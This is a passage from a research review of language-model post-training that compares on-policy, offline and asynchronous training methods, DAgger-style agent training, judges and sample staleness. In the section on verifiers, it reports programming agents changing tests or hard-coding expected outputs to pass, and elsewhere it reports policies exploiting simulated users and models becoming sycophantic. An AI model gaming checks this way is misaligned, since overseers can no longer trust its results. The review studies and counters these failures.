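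Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of the problems before this training. Training on 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs raised this to 39.0%, which was 4.6 points better than training on 2,000 full expert runs. With 3,000 expert runs, the student reached only 36.0%. The researchers collected the corrected runs before fine-tuning began, so the dataset was fixed. The gain came from including states the student was likely to reach.

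Fresh states helped only when the actions came from an expert. Training on runs completed entirely by the student severely reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's performance, although all of those runs had passed the tests. With 2,000 expert runs added to the corrected ones, the student reached 40.0%, but only 31.8% when the loss also covered its own part of the corrected runs. Removing the filter for repetitive runs gave 36.4%. An agent can reach a correct solution by chance after reading the same file twenty times, and training on that run reinforces the repetition.

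Lauffer and colleagues also measured how the student's histories differed from the expert's over the course of a run. They turned each history into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and compared the two distributions at every turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly, even for students trained to imitate the expert. This shows that covariate shift grows, but it doesn't show that errors grow, since two programmers who search a repository in a different order will also have increasingly different histories, and both may succeed.

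*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the original DAgger more closely. At every turn of a run, the teacher proposes an action, and either that action or the student's is chosen at random and carried out. The student always trains on the teacher's proposal. Each round collects new runs, with the teacher acting often in early rounds and less often later. In a variant, the teacher takes over at some point and finishes the run, as in the work of Lauffer and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, excluding 34 that would not run.

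| Training | Who acts during data collection | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO with test results as reward | Student | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Teacher completes the student's run | Student, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixing | Either, chosen at every turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

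DAgger-style training beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.4 and 6.4 points. With the smaller model, on-policy distillation, in which the student takes every action, improved on supervised fine-tuning by much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to early runs in which a weak student makes no progress, so the teacher gives feedback on situations the student can't recover from. The two methods also use different losses, which could explain some of the gap. GRPO, the only method without a teacher, barely helped, but it trained on 293 selected tasks while the others had 2,338.

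Supervised fine-tuning helped mostly by getting the model to submit a solution more often. The smaller model submitted one in 52% of runs before training and 98% after fine-tuning. The share of submitted solutions that solved the problem rose only from about 21% to 23%, compared with 28% for DAgger-style training. The untrained model may have submitted mainly on easier problems, which would inflate its share.

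As a more direct test, Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on histories the student produced. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with more training. Under both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10. These results fit covariate shift, but ruling out ordinary overfitting would also require measuring the divergence on the teacher's histories, which should keep falling if the student's own states are the problem.

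Agents for other tasks have had similar problems. *LLM4Cov* (2026) trains models to write tests for hardware designs, and it collects new runs in stages so that the training data keeps up with the student as it changes. It cites earlier work on web agents that identified training on expert runs as a central cause of failure. The main results of both software studies average over tasks of every length, so they don't show whether the benefit of training on the student's own states increases with task length.

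### Simulated users, late rewards and irreversible actions

REFUEL and MTPO used language models as simulated users in training. Real people lose patience, change their minds and leave. A policy may also learn to exploit habits that only the simulated user has. A real user remembers the conversation before a reset, so a developer can't see how the same person would have answered a different reply. Replaying the text is enough to reset a simulated user, but resetting a software agent's environment also requires restoring files and any running programs to their earlier state.

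Training with a reward only at the end of a task is difficult when the agent rarely succeeds. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time, leaving no difference to learn from. Training the agent on a teacher's action at every turn avoids this problem, but it requires a stronger model as the teacher, and a student that mostly imitates its teacher will find it hard to surpass it.

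Fresh interaction also requires a lot of text generation. For a REFUEL comparison that starts at the second turn of a five-turn conversation, the assistant writes nine replies, five in the first version and four in the second, and the user answers most of them. Comparing two final replies to a recorded history requires generating only those two replies. Xiong and colleagues generated 30 attempts for each of 60,000 prompts, a total of 1.8 million attempts.

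The experiments also provide little evidence about irreversible mistakes. When an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends a message to the wrong person, recoverability is poor, and an expert who takes over afterwards has nothing useful to demonstrate. Lauffer and colleagues' filter makes this gap worse because it removes runs that fail the tests, including those ruined by the student's early actions, so the student trains only on mistakes that the expert could fix. The loss also ignores the student's own actions, so training doesn't discourage the action that did the damage. DAgger-style labels can help because the teacher proposes a better action in the state just before the mistake. Reinforcement learning can also help by giving the ruined run a low reward, but the agent has to make the mistake during training, which is acceptable only in a copy of the environment where it does no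 harm.

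## Comparisons of complete training methods and the record of released models

Developers have to choose a complete training method, with its own loss, judge, source of responses and settings. Published comparisons show which method did best on a benchmark, but the methods usually differ in several ways besides how fresh their data is.

### Two comparisons from 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, set out to explain why many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO when OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two dialogue datasets and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on two sets of programming problems. They also ran DPO in rounds, generating new responses from the policy and labelling them with either a reward model or the problems' test cases.

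| Task and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | DPO in rounds | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a reward model not used in training | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, safe responses (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved within five attempts (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, test problems solved with ten submissions (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

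PPO's margins in dialogue were modest. When GPT-4 compared responses on HH-RLHF, PPO beat offline DPO 42% to 30%, with 28% ties, and beat iterative DPO 36% to 28%. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful.

Better use of the stored data also closed much of the safety gap. Offline DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time when the starting model had no supervised training on SafeRLHF. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful.

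On the programming tasks, DPO in rounds did worse than supervised fine-tuning, even with fresh responses and a nearly perfect judge. However, some of its data did not come from the policy, because on APPS Xu and colleagues used a stored solution as the preferred response whenever the model found no correct program.

Tuning mattered more than the choice of method. A basic version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems. Normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better an action is than average) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. Tuning therefore added 26 points, while the tuned PPO led DPO in rounds by only about 10, so the basic version would have ranked below DPO in rounds.

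Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made DPO online without changing its loss. At each step, the policy wrote two responses and a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, chose between them. Human raters then compared the online and offline policies.

| Task | Loss | Online wins (%) | Ties (%) | Offline wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
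| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |
| Summarisation | IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| Summarisation | SLiC, which penalises pairs whose margin is too small | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 |

These are large margins, and the human raters had no part in the online training. But the offline runs used stored human labels and the online runs used labels from PaLM 2-L, so the labeler changed as well as the responses. An offline run on the stored pairs, relabeled by PaLM 2-L, would have shown how much the change of labeler contributed.

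Guo and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of mismatch in offline training. The first exists from the start if other models wrote the stored responses. The second develops during training as the policy moves away from its starting point. Sampling responses once from the starting model removes the first mismatch, but removing the second requires sampling repeatedly from the policy as it changes.

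### Changing only how often the sampler is updated

Lanchantin and colleagues focused on the second mismatch. Even their offline runs used responses from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied the refresh interval $s$, the number of updates before the sampling model receives the latest parameters. They also compared DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has become common for training reasoning models.

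In GRPO, the policy writes a group of $N$ responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer less likely, including any correct steps in the wrong answer. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

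GRPO inherits from PPO a correction for slightly old samples. For each token, it computes the ratio $u_t$ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big\{u_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective any further. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's correction assumes a separate advantage for each step, whereas GRPO uses one for the whole response. They therefore ran GRPO only with samples from the current model and varied $s$ only for DPO.

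For mathematics, DPO paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. For instruction following, it paired the responses that the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored highest and lowest for each real user request. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and the score on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of difficult requests. GPT-4o judged the last two.

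| Training | $s$ | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

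Offline DPO improved on the starting model, but every run with refreshed samples did better. On NuminaMath, the most precise of these measures, the three DPO runs that used refreshed samples were within 0.3 points of one another and about 3 points ahead of offline DPO. The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.6 points, but they reflect only variation from repeated sampling of answers, not variation between training runs.

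Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, whereas Xu and colleagues found a large gap between PPO and iterative DPO on programming tasks. Online DPO refreshes its training data much more often than iterative DPO, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks, starting models and settings also differed.

Two details complicate the comparison with offline DPO. In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO updated the reference model as well as the sampler, while offline DPO kept the original reference. In the instruction runs, training used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32 for up to 1,500 steps, or about 48 passes through the prompts. The semi-online and online runs generated new responses on later passes, while offline DPO reused the stored ones, so some of its disadvantage may come from repetition. Neither detail can explain both results, because the instruction runs all kept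 the same reference model and the mathematics runs had more than 250,000 problems.

The preferred responses did not become much less likely in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. Adding a supervised loss on those responses, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, did not help. This suggests that refreshed pairs can avoid some of the displacement seen in offline training.

### How fresh the data must be

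If the sampler is updated every $s$ steps, its responses are on average $(s-1)/2$ updates old when the policy trains on them, which is 4.5 updates for $s = 10$ and 49.5 for $s = 100$. On mathematics, even the older samples did no measurable harm.

The evidence for instruction following is less clear. On Arena-Hard, the run with $s = 10$ scored 7 points below online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but less than 1 point below with an earlier GPT-4 model. Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable with their settings for this task, where 100 updates would have gone through the same responses more than three times.

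The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness. A policy trained with a high learning rate may change more in ten updates than another does in 100, so an interval that works in one run may fail in another. But the results agree with Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which performance fell only when the online data was thoroughly shuffled. If new kinds of mistakes appear during training, feedback on them can apparently still be useful some updates later.

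### When stored responses work better

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues found that whether on-policy data works best depends on the model. They trained five models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either stored pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from various language models, or new pairs generated by the current policy. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

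| First round, then second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
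| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, Llama-3, which already had preference training, gained about three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones. Zephyr, which had only supervised fine-tuning, gained less than half as much from its own responses as from stored ones. But after a round on stored data, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses, and training in this order gave by far its best result. The other three models did better with stored data in every comparison, but many of those differences are small, given that a win rate of 5% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

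Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model's responses reflect little of what the judge prefers, and it needs varied responses to train on. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes reasonably good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of using on-policy data, they also trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3. These responses were better than the preferred ones in UltraFeedback, but the two in each pair were more alike than in UltraFeedback's pairs.

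| Data | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Gain in a second round, after stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Stored UltraFeedback responses | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's responses | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 | 12.5 |

Llama-3's responses were off-policy for Zephyr, yet they followed the same pattern as Zephyr's own. Much of the apparent advantage of on-policy data may therefore come from pairing similar, good responses. Zephyr's own responses still gave the larger gain in the second round, although the win rates without length control were nearly equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%. Three datasets are too few to establish that variety and quality were the properties that mattered.

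Their test for the boundary between the stages is simple:

1. For each prompt, take two new responses from the policy and two from the stored dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each new response with each stored one, which makes four comparisons.
3. If the new responses win more than half of all comparisons, train on the policy's own responses. Otherwise, use the stored data.

Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr won 40% before training and 66% after a round of training on stored data. Across the five models, the test picked the better source of training data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when it won 58% of its comparisons but stored data still worked better. The test used 2,000 prompts and took about 3.2% as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

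In effect, the test checks whether the policy already writes better responses than those in the dataset. If it doesn't, stored responses from stronger models can include kinds of responses that the policy would rarely generate itself. This fits the work on coverage and exploration, where on-policy sampling fails when the starting model almost never produces a good response.

This is evidence against the rule that on-policy data are always best, but not against covariate shift. The higher quality of outdated responses, or of responses from other models, can outweigh the harm the shift does. The two studies also use different names for similar data. Lanchantin and colleagues would call the "on-policy" pairs in Sun and colleagues' first round offline, because they all came from the starting model. With batches of 128, each round took about 480 updates without new samples, so even the second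 round's data were much less fresh than those in semi-online training with $s = 100$.

Fresh data didn't always help Llama-3 either. When Sun and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with SLiC, training the model for one round on stored data and then one on its own responses reduced its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### What developers disclose

Several recent technical reports describe training that combines stored responses from other models with fresh responses from the policy. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) give further details about these models. The table also includes two newer models, described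 in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model and stage | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them | Rounds and freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, supervised fine-tuning | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Nobody; the model imitates them | One stage, 2.3 million stored examples |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | Qwen3 32B, paired with worse responses | A rule that prefers the stronger source | One stage, about 200,000 stored pairs |
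| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | Other models, including a pool of 23 | The same rule for 125,000 pairs and GPT-4.1 for another 125,000 | One stage, about 260,000 stored pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, reinforcement learning | The policy | Automatic verification | New responses throughout |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | Recent versions of the policy | Task verifiers, and a model that looks for cheating | New responses throughout, on average five versions old |
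| Solar Open 2, final stage | The policy | Several teacher models, through on-policy distillation | New responses throughout |

Earlier models followed similar sequences. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as a large-scale application of GRPO to problems with checkable answers, with further training on open-ended tasks. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3 was trained on off-policy responses and then on-policy ones, using a supervised objective.

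The published comparisons mostly concern the order and value of whole training stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous generation of Olmo models, found that the final reinforcement learning stage consistently improved models of more than one size. *Olmo 3* reports gains from all three stages, and larger gains from reinforcement learning when it followed DPO than when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning. Stored preference data therefore helped prepare the model for online training, as they did for Zephyr.

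One possible reason is that DPO leaves fewer problems on which every attempt fails, and those problems give GRPO no training signal. But the Olmo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, because reinforcement learning also changes the judge, loss and prompts.

The choice of stored pairs can also have side effects that later online training doesn't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that Olmo 3 7B's tendency to agree with users more than doubled after DPO and persisted through reinforcement learning. The tendency was weaker after DPO on only the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 than after DPO on only the pairs made with the stronger-source rule. According to the paper, even data that are neutral in themselves can pass on the habit.

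The model that writes demonstrations can also affect how useful later training looks. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning with AI feedback to using a weaker model for the demonstrations than for the feedback. In that case, the later stage may help mainly by giving the policy access to a stronger model.

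### Sampling costs and stale responses

Online training has to generate every response it learns from. In their single-task runs, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and another 8 for generation, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens. Agent tasks take longer and vary more in length. Suppose 64 attempts run in parallel, and 63 finish in 5 minutes while one takes an hour. If training waits for the last attempt, the machines generating responses are busy only about 10% of the time.

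Developers avoid this delay with asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps learning from completed attempts while others are still running. An attempt may begin under one version of the policy and end under another. Beam's developers let unfinished attempts continue with the updated parameters and discard those that exceed a deadline. If versions are one update apart, the average lag of five versions is about what refreshing every 11 updates would give. That is well within the range that did no harm in the mathematics experiments, but the comparison is rough because Beam's tasks, algorithm and learning rate may differ greatly.

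Solar Open 2 trains on an attempt only if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh, and excludes the stale tokens at its beginning from the loss. This keeps long, compute-intensive attempts that a simple age limit would discard. However, the early decisions in those attempts receive no direct training, which matters if early mistakes are the most damaging.

Asynchronous training can also change which tasks the policy learns from. Short attempts finish first, so the first batches would contain too many of them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* warns that the policy might then learn a false connection between length and reward. To prevent this, the model's developers generate surplus attempts before the first update. Discarding attempts that miss a deadline may create a similar bias.

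*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tests PACE, a method that limits how stale training samples can be. In single-turn and multi-turn mathematics, PACE gave better validation results than unfiltered asynchronous training while keeping most of the time that asynchronous training saves. Some stale samples are therefore harmful enough to be worth removing, even though a moderate average delay is often tolerable.

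Judging new responses can cost more than generating them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for research experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert judge, using up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers treated training directly on the expert's scores as an upper limit on performance but considered it impractical for ordinary training. They used the expert's written comments to improve a cheaper judge based on Haiku 4.5 instead. This method is a compromise between using a frozen reward model and having the expert judge every response.

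### Dependence on one judge and loss of variety

Guo and colleagues showed that a judge can strongly shape a policy. When they instructed the language model judge to prefer short responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction runs, the reward model favoured long responses without being instructed to, and responses grew longer during training. The researchers corrected for this when choosing which version of the policy to keep.

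The damage can also appear on tasks that the judge never scores. Online DPO on user requests raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 62.8% but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on user requests and mathematics together, with a separate judge for each, gave a win rate of 65.6% and Math500 accuracy of 57.3%. When the two kinds of training were done one after the other, Math500 accuracy was 33.3% with mathematics first and 54.7% with user requests first.

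Automatic verifiers have their own weaknesses. A programming agent may change the tests or write the expected outputs directly into its code. Beam's developers had a second judge inspect attempts that passed, and gave those that cheated the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. They updated the judge's instructions during training as the policy discovered new tricks. Judging fresh responses has a clear practical benefit here, because a dataset fixed in advance could not have included those tricks, although the policy discovered them because it was training against the verifier.

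Online training can also make a policy's responses less varied. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities fell sharply whenever training was online or semi-online, with both DPO and GRPO. It did not appear to fall in offline DPO, but they measured it there on the stored responses, so they could have missed a decline in the policy's new ones. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably solve the problem. The decline was smaller in the instruction runs.

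Less variety eventually weakens the learning signal in online training, because the responses in a GRPO group more often earn the same reward. This is harmless if the policy already reliably solves the problem, but a policy that always gives the same wrong answer may never produce one that earns a reward.

### Adoption by developers

The widespread use of online training shows that developers find it worthwhile, but it is weak evidence about why the method works, because they would make the same choice whether fresh responses improved coverage, controlled drift or took advantage of the generation-verification gap. Cost also affects the choice. When a program can check answers to mathematics or coding problems, judging each new response costs little, and collecting a fixed set of human comparisons offers little advantage.

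Developers also seldom change one thing at a time. A new model may have a better starting point, more prompts, a stronger judge and more computing power as well as fresher data. Developers' reports describe the final method in most detail, and a failed alternative may have been tuned much less. The 26-point effect of tuning PPO shows how much tuning can matter.

Developers still use fixed data, as Olmo 3's DPO stage shows. If their adoption of online methods counted as evidence that offline training fails because of compounding errors, their continued use of offline stages would count as evidence against that claim.
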